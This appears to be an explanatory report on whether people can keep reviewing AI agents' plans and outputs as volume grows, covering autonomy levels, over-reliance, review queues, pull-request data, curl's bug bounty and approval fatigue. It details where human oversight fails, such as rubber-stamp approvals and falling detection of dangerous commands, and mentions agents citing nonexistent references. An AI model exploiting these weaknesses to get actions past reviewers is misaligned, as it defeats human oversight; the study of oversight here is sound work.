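# Can people keep checking AI plans and outputs as the volume grows?

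## What reviewing an AI system's work involves

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) examines what an AI system proposes or has produced, then accepts, rejects or corrects it. Much of the research on review deals with single recommendations, such as a price or a diagnosis. But more and more output comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent may state a plan (the steps it intends to take), run dozens of commands, write documents along the way and finish with a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.

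AI systems now produce plans and outputs faster than the people responsible for them can read them. Whether review can keep pace depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse: how much the system produces, how often it is wrong, how much of its work people check, and what share of the errors in that checked work they find.

### The points at which a person can check

A person can check an agent before it starts by approving its plan. While the agent works, the person can approve each action or watch the run. Afterwards, they can read the finished output and, later, audit the logs.

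How developers build a product determines which of these checks it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The essay treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. It names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

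As an *operator*, the user plans and leads the work, and the agent assists by suggesting search queries, summarizing a report on request and completing lines of code. Nothing the agent suggests takes effect until the user approves it, so the user checks each action individually while the context is still fresh.

A *collaborator* shares the task with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it by adding or deleting steps and keeps some steps to do themselves (in the example, generating hypotheses and analyzing datasets). The two then work in parallel and can add their findings to a shared document. The user can take over if the agent starts repeating a paper search or citing references that do not exist.

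When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads. It still submits a plan, revises it in response to comments, and asks as it works which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user may no longer be able to edit the work or take it over, but can pause the run, request changes and have the agent redo earlier steps.

An *approver* sees the plan for information only. Before the run, the user lists the actions that need permission, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent then stops for those actions, for consequential actions that need a signature, and for obstacles it cannot resolve alone.

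The *observer* has activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and no way to steer.

People in every role can still read the finished output, but they differ in how much of it they have already seen. An operator has handled every piece of the report, while an observer sees all of it, including the code and figures, for the first time and has to reconstruct from the logs how the agent produced it.

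Scales of this sort are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation, and it adopts the five user roles. The roles describe designs, and the essay by Feng and colleagues offers no measurements of how well people perform in any of them. Feng and colleagues also give a reason not to judge an agent's safety by its level alone. Suppose one agent can earn revenue entirely on its own, and another can do it only once a user clicks to approve. If the user approves as a matter of course, the two carry similar risks. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role. It also acknowledges that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, a user who intervenes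 may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how quickly a product can change its users' role. Users can approve a plan, answer a permission prompt for each command, or read a finished pull request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its subscription plans have skipped the per-command prompts since August 14, 2026, unless the user had chosen otherwise. A separate automated system, called a classifier, now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, users have to approve actions manually again. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. At Nuro, one of the companies that run Claude Code this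 way, research agents work overnight and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

Anthropic justifies the change partly with evidence that people catch fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grows. It still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For everything else, people shift from reviewing each action to reviewing the finished product, which is longer and arrives later.

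### Accepting and rejecting

Wherever the check takes place, two facts settle how it turns out: whether the AI's output is right, and whether the person accepts it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects or redoes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the standard definitions of over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice, so a survey of how much people trust an AI system cannot fill in the table.

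Automation bias and automation complacency can both lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs. Automation bias means giving a machine's suggestion more weight than the other available evidence warrants. For example, a reviewer sees a failing test but still believes the agent's statement that the code works. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for some time. In this case, the reviewer never sees the failing test because they stopped opening the test results weeks ago.

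*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system whose advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in only 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. By subtraction, they accepted correct advice in 54.2% of trials and incorrect advice in 15.3%.

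Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart slightly. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, and they responded appropriately in only about 64% of trials. Accepting everything would have been appropriate in 75%. These were online participants appraising cars, and an engineer reading code in a familiar system may well be better at telling right from wrong. Still, the result suggests that rejecting more advice doesn't necessarily mean reviewing it better.

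The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well people review AI advice either. The AI system in this experiment drew on photographs and technical specifications, and some participants could see what each source suggested. When they saw that the two agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues had set the accuracy at 75% in both conditions, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

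*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) objects to measures of reliance that simply count acceptances, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have deferred to the AI or may already have held the same wrong opinion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by considering only cases in which the person's own recommendation differs from the AI's, and defines reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also takes the person's first answer into account, and defines over-reliance as occurring only when someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches.

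These definitions are better for a psychologist who wants to isolate the influence of the advice, but they require a first answer. A reviewer of an agent's work rarely has one, because people don't write their own version of a long pull request before reading the agent's. An error that gets through also does the same damage whether the reviewer deferred to the agent or independently agreed with it. The simple table is therefore more useful here, as long as readers don't assume a psychological cause for every case in its lower left cell.

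### Counting the errors that get through

That lower left cell can be estimated with a short formula:

**Undetected errors = N × p × (1 − s × h)**

N is the number of outputs an AI system produces. The error rate, p, is the share of them that are wrong or harmful, so the system makes N × p errors. The share reviewed, s, is the fraction of outputs that a person examines at all, and the detection rate, h, is the share of errors in those outputs that the reviewer catches. Reviewers therefore catch a share s × h of all errors, and the remaining 1 − s × h escape. An output that nobody examines counts as accepted.

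The numbers below are made up for illustration. Suppose a team receives 100 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and reads every one. Later it gets a much better AI system and uses it much more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 2% |
| Errors made | 10 | 20 |
| Share reviewed (s) | 100% | 50% |
| Detection rate (h) | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 6 | 4 |
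| **Undetected errors** | **4** | **16** |

The AI became five times more reliable, but undetected errors quadrupled. They doubled once because volume grew faster than reliability improved, which raised the total number of errors from 10 to 20. They doubled again because review became weaker and missed 80% of errors instead of 40%. The team caught fewer errors even though it read 500 outputs instead of 100. It found one error for every 125 outputs read, compared with roughly one for every 17 before.

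Someone who uses a single output is better off than before, because 1.6% of outputs now contain an undetected error, down from 4%. But whoever is responsible for all thousand outputs is worse off, because the total number of undetected errors has quadrupled.

To get back to four undetected errors at the new volume and error rate, the team would have to read all 1,000 outputs and catch 80% of the errors, a higher share than it ever caught when there were only 100 outputs. Alternatively, it could leave its reviewing as it is and wait for an AI system that errs in 0.5% of cases.

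In the formula, complacency lowers s when people stop opening items and lowers h when they open items but only skim them. Automation bias lowers only h, because the reviewer has the evidence in view but discounts it.

The formula simplifies in several ways. It assumes that errors are as common in the reviewed items as in the rest, but a team that samples the riskier outputs will catch more than that. It treats h as independent of the other terms, although detection tends to fall as reviewers repeat the same check. It counts all errors equally, whether a misplaced comma or a deleted database. It also assumes that catching an error is as good as preventing it, which is true when someone corrects a plan before the run but often false when an audit finds the error a week later.

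The detection rate also doesn't measure under-reliance, which is rejecting correct outputs. A reviewer who rejected every output would have a detection rate of 100% but would discard all the correct outputs too.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Human review is becoming a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes some uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm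 a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The article also names automation bias, saying overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. This is looser than the definition above, since it covers over-reliance itself as well as a cause of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the legal consequences of writing this psychological concept into a statute. They find that responsibility is divided unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that deploy them.

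Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. It sets no detection rate, and a reviewer can know about automation bias and still miss an error. How strict the duty is in practice will depend on how authorities test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether the oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but measuring how often people press it when they should requires an experiment with known errors.

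None of this binds anyone yet. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before that date. The recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

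## How much AI systems produce and how much people can read

Items awaiting review form a queue, and the reviewer examines them one at a time. How long they wait depends mostly on how close their arrival rate is to the reviewer's maximum rate.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Two numbers describe a simple queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of items that come in per day. Review capacity, μ, is the number that the reviewer can examine properly per day. The standard textbook model, called M/M/1, has a single reviewer, items that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary a lot from one item to the next. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

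**Mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)**

For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Mean time per item | Average number of items in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 20 | 200% | no stable average | grows by 10 a day |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds only 19% more work, but items take four times as long to get through review because a reviewer can't save idle time for later. If nothing comes in on Monday morning, those free hours don't help when six items arrive that afternoon. With 8 arrivals a day there is enough slack to clear such bunches, and with 9.5 there is hardly any. Agents that work overnight and deliver everything in the morning, as at Nuro, produce bigger bunches than those in the model, so their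 output will wait longer than the formula predicts.

With 20 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. After 20 working days it holds 200 items, and a new item at the back will wait 20 working days. Unless someone adds reviewers or slows the agents down, either items will wait longer and longer, the reviewer will spend less time on each one, or some will go unread.

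Reading only some of the items and reading all of them faster both let more errors through. Suppose a reviewer has 20 items but only enough time to read 10 properly, and catches 60% of the errors in items read properly. Reading 10 properly then catches 30% of all errors. Spending half the usual time on each of the 20 is better only if the reviewer still catches more than 30% of errors at that speed.

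The model also assumes that arrivals don't slow down when the queue grows, which is true only of some agents. An agent in a conversation with its user waits for an answer after each piece of work, so a slow reader slows the agent. An agent that files pull requests on its own keeps filing them whether or not anyone has read the earlier ones.

### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, usage data, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews with employees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the study's finding that in March 2026 the company's AI agents worked more hours than its people for the first time. By August the interactive agents alone, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every employee hour. In research teams the ratio was 19 to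 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study assumes a 40-hour week for each person and counts agent hours by adding up the running time of all agents and subagents (helpers that an agent starts), excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Five subagents that search in parallel for an hour therefore count as five hours, so a ratio of 6 agent hours to 1 human hour doesn't imply that agents do six times as much useful work as people. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing except review would have only ten minutes to check each hour of agent work. At 19 to 1, they would have about three minutes.

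Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post on the study, that the researchers converted the average number of tokens per session (the word fragments in which language models produce text) into the time a person would need just to read them. Checking takes longer than reading, since a reviewer may have to open a cited document or rerun a calculation. But few people need to see every line an agent writes, so the estimate is a better measure of how much agents produce than of how much employees ought to review.

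People don't read everything AI agents produce, and the agents wait for them. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and Diario TI gives the same figure for time spent waiting for new instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes it as 80% of session *delays*, which would be a much weaker finding. Even if agents do wait for 80% of session time, not all of that time is a review backlog. Someone may have read the result and be thinking about what to ask next, or may be away from their desk.

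It's also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent does no harm if the person it's waiting for is doing something more valuable.

How employees spend their own time is more worrying for review. The study uses the term "meta-work" for setting up, directing and monitoring agents, including building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Good monitoring tools may eventually let one person check more, but building them takes hours from the same people who are supposed to read the output, so the time for review can shrink while the amount of output grows.

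Anthropic is not a typical employer, because it makes and sells the agents and its employees are unusually good at using them. Diario TI notes that Wilmers and colleagues caution against applying the results to the wider labor market. Employees also chose when to adopt the tools, and those with ambitious projects may have had more reason to. Commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose about fivefold in roughly six months, but more commits don't necessarily mean more value. Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between human and agent code on several signs of later correction or deletion, but they acknowledge that these signs miss other aspects of quality.

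Checking also takes time in ordinary offices. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They reported that AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. And 41% said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked, which probably means they hadn't reviewed it properly. These figures are people's own estimates, and Glean, which sells workplace AI, sponsors the institute that published them.

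### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of a review queue under pressure. It follows an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for the AI coding tools and didn't cap their use.

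Output had doubled by the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more and longer pull requests to read.

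AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use didn't change during those months as a control group. At the usage level of April 2026, this gives an increase of about 1.5 times. Two alternative methods give smaller average effects of adoption, neither significant at the 5% level. Whatever the cause, someone still has to deal with the pull requests in the review queue.

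Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. A reviewer who had been using 80% of their capacity would now need 160%, and in the simple model the queue would grow without limit. In practice, all three of the things that could change under the extra load did change.

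He and colleagues measured the time within which nine out of ten pull requests went from first commit to being merged or closed. For pull requests that got a substantive human review, meaning one with at least one written comment, this time rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, but only because more of them were skipping substantive review.

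The remaining reviews also became less substantive. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. Such a reviewer is probably looking less closely at each pull request, although silent approvals don't prove this, since good code may need no comment. Repeatedly approving code may itself make reviewers less attentive.

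The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages understate the change, because they leave out the growth in volume. If the shares apply to the same period as the 3.1-fold increase, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, divided roughly as follows:

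| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People did more reviewing than before, including more of the careful kind, but they couldn't keep up with the volume. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

It's less clear that this did any damage. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so the extra bug fixes seem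 to reflect more activity in general rather than a particular need to repair AI-authored code.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality here, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they become lenient, they merge more bad code and the rate still looks healthy. Reverts are better evidence, since bad code should eventually cause problems that lead someone to undo the change. But someone has to notice the problem and trace it to a particular change first, and security holes and code that is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for years. The company may also have marked safer changes as AI-authored more often, which would make AI-authored code look better than it is when compared with other code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

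The flat revert rate has at least three possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The AI tools may have made fewer serious errors than the developers did. Or the silent approvals of 2024 may never have prevented many reverts, in which case the company lost little by dropping some of them. These explanations have very different implications for a company that wants to copy the arrangement, but the data can't distinguish between them.

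### Public repositories and curl's bug bounty

A company can decide how much its own developers submit, but anyone can send a pull request to a public project on GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is developed. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Researchers mostly study pull requests from these agents through a dataset called AIDev. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents across 116,211 repositories. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 155,000 hours to read them all.

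The number of comments on these pull requests is a poor measure of how many people reviewed them. Some comments come from other agents, and some human comments are instructions to the agent that wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) therefore separates comments that steer an agent and comments that deal with automation from other human review. This matters for oversight because a person who tells an agent to try again after a failed test may never have looked at the code.

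*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. Among those that do, automated agents account for a substantial part of the review activity, and people often steer the agent instead of reviewing the code independently. This resembles the pattern at the company that He and colleagues studied, but many GitHub repositories have only one active developer, whose own code nobody would have reviewed either. Comparing agent code with human-written code in the same repositories would help, but it's hard to do. *VeeReview* found no eligible human pull request in the same repository for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests it tried to match.

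When people do review AI-generated code, it may take them more effort than human-written code. Another study in the same summary covered 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-authored pull requests got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They matched pull requests by author and month and adjusted for size, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. AI-generated code doesn't seem quicker to review in either study, so reviewers can't count on getting faster as the volume rises.

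Even a small number of submissions can overwhelm reviewers, as happened at curl, an open-source tool for transferring data. In January 2026 its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bug bounty program, which had paid people for reporting security flaws since April 2019. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions had arrived within 16 hours, and 20 since the start of the year.

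An agent can write 20 vulnerability reports in an afternoon. Each one is a claim that attackers could exploit the maintainers' software, and disproving a false claim can take far longer than making it up. Stenberg wrote that the submissions took "a serious mental toll to manage and sometimes also a long time to debunk", in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*. The person who sends a false report bears almost none of this burden and, while the bounty lasted, could win money if the maintainers accepted the report.

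LWN recounts that Stenberg tried to filter the reports before giving up on the bounty. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. He also couldn't easily sort the queue by urgency, because he said every report was labeled "critical".

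Banning AI-assisted reports would also have excluded some good ones. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. So the project stopped paying for reports but kept accepting them. The project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

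### Should people cap AI output at what they can review?

Curl ended its bounty to try to reduce submissions to a number its maintainers could handle. Other teams also have reason to limit how much they send to review. If a reviewer can properly examine 10 items a day and agents produce 20, the other 10 lengthen the wait or tempt the reviewer to skim. Pull requests also go out of date while they wait, because the code they were written for keeps changing. A team could therefore cap the number of items awaiting review and stop its agents whenever they reach the cap. The time Anthropic's agents spend waiting for their users is also less wasteful than it looks, because the agents aren't adding to the users' unread work.

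The main objection to a cap is that much AI output never needs a human reader. An agent may run dozens of searches to write one paragraph, but its user needs only the paragraph and perhaps a few of the sources. Financial Express mentions an Anthropic sales representative who used AI to build a dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. If the dashboard shows a wrong total, the person who asked for it is well placed to notice, and the damage is probably small. A cap on total output is meant to protect reviewers, but it would also block harmless work like this that they were never going to read.

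This objection is right that counting every agent hour or token, as the reading-time estimate does, greatly overstates how much people need to check. The evidence from pull requests is harder to interpret. The company in He and colleagues' study acted in line with the objection by letting an increasing share of its code bypass human review, and the flat revert rate supports that decision. But its review queue was already under strain, so it may have exempted code because reviewers lacked time rather than because the code was safe. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside those for output, and tracking which code people no longer read.

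If low-risk outputs are exempt from review, their number can grow without using reviewers' time. When agents produce λ outputs a day and a share f of them need review, the team must keep f × λ below μ, the number its reviewers can handle in a day. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 items a day and the team wants reviews to finish an average of half a day after items arrive. The reviewer can then receive 8 items a day, which is 40% of the outputs if agents produce 20 a day but only 4% if they produce 200.

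Meanwhile, the number of exempt outputs grows from 12 a day to 192. If 1% of them are wrong, the errors that no person had a chance to catch rise from about one every eight days to almost two a day. The error rate in the exempt group would have to fall to about 0.06% to keep that number constant. But it could easily rise instead, because the team would be exempting kinds of work it once thought risky enough to review. Automated checks may catch some of these errors, and the team can tolerate more of them if they do little harm and are easy to reverse.

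Whether to cap the volume of AI output depends on the work. A team whose agents mostly produce personal dashboards can let output grow well past what anyone could read. The curl maintainers have to read every report, because any one of them might describe a real vulnerability in their software. When nearly every item needs a person to review it and there is no money for more reviewers, the only option left is to limit how many items arrive.

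## How attention falls over many approvals

Even when a team keeps its review queue short, it still depends on the share of errors its reviewers notice in the items they read. This detection rate, h in the formula for undetected errors, tends to fall when a watch is long, when errors are rare, and when an automated system behaves consistently while its overseer is busy with something else. Someone who approves an agent's commands all afternoon may face all of these conditions at once. Approval fatigue is the resulting decline in scrutiny over many requests.

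### Long watches

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watching a display for hours. In experiments he published in 1948, participants watched the hand of a clock-like dial move in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

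Participants did better when they worked shorter shifts, took breaks, or got feedback from Mackworth on their performance. A company can easily give its reviewers breaks, but feedback is harder because someone who approves a harmful command may not find out until something fails weeks later, if at all.

Watching a dial also differs from answering approval requests. Anyone who looks away for a moment can miss a double step on the dial, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Reviewers who set their own pace can therefore recover from a lapse in attention, but they can also stop checking too soon.

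### Rare errors

People stop looking too soon mainly when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, a little like x-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since replicated this low-prevalence effect with simple and complex images.

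People seem to search differently when targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that they typically raise fewer false alarms but also miss a larger share of the targets, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. They also give up sooner on images in which they haven't found a target. A developer who hasn't seen a harmful command in weeks may likewise read less of each command and explain away an option that looks odd.

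Some misses are slips by people who have answered "no" too many times in a row. In simple displays, people catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. With realistic x-ray images of luggage, however, allowing corrections doesn't remove the effect.

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly corrects an agent's small mistakes may therefore still miss a rare command that deletes a database.

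When errors become rarer, fewer go undetected overall, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 50% to 1% and its reviewer's miss rate rises from 7% to 30%, as in the tool search. Out of 1,000 outputs, the number of undetected errors falls from 35 to 3. It would have fallen to 0.7 if the reviewer had stayed as alert as before, so lower attention cancels only a small part of the improvement in this example.

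Lost attention is hard to restore. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and others tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on their answers, but it also produced more false alarms. This result is some evidence for planting known test errors in a reviewer's queue, and it gives little support to telling people to take their time.

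### Automation that behaves consistently

The people checking the dial and the photographs had no machine advice. Most AI output comes from a system that has usually been right so far, and the reviewer often has other work to do.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied a similar situation with 40 people who used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

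After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was poor throughout, so people can become complacent even about a system that doesn't deserve much trust. They may stop checking something that keeps behaving the same way.

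But when monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey likewise concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This is more encouraging for someone whose whole job is to review AI output than for a developer who answers permission prompts in the middle of a project or an employee who directs several agents between meetings.

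### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on approval prompts for a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

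The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

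If Anthropic had used both checks, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than with the classifier alone. Testers rejected about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognize too, which makes human approval a weak backup.

Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with all the laboratory findings above, since the sessions were long, each had a single dangerous command, and the agent had asked only for routine permissions until then. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three conditions.

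Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, though. Even early in a session, testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. If shorter sessions had kept everyone at the early detection rate, testers would have caught about 17% of dangerous commands overall instead of 13.6%.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous command late or whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who rush through prompts reach the fiftieth one sooner, so the late group may have contained more hasty people to begin with.

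Anthropic sells both the agent and the classifier, and it published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default in Claude Code. It didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in this study, so the 89% doesn't show how well the classifier tells dangerous commands from safe ones.

The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. It could be too low because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose in a test environment. A developer whose unsaved work is at risk has more reason to read a prompt. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Harmful commands in real projects may be less obvious, so the figure could also be too high.

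Anthropic's usage data are consistent with inattention but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is correct if nearly all the commands are safe, and they reject a much larger share of the plans that Claude presents. The number of people who avoid seeing prompts is more telling. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users are reviewing a smaller share of commands rather than getting worse at spotting errors in what they review, and this does at least as much damage to a safeguard that relies on them.

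### When better AI gets less attention

People pay too little attention when they are tired or distracted, but they may also decide that close attention isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who receives an AI recommendation and can either follow it or study the application closely. In the model, close study takes effort but always leads to the right decision.

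A better AI can lead to worse decisions even when the recruiter using it behaves sensibly. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of studying an application closely subtracts 0.15. If the AI's recommendation leaves the recruiter 80% sure, following it is worth 0.80 and studying the application is worth 0.85, so the recruiter studies it and decides correctly. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 90% sure, following the recommendation is worth 0.90, so the recruiter follows it, and one in ten such decisions is wrong.

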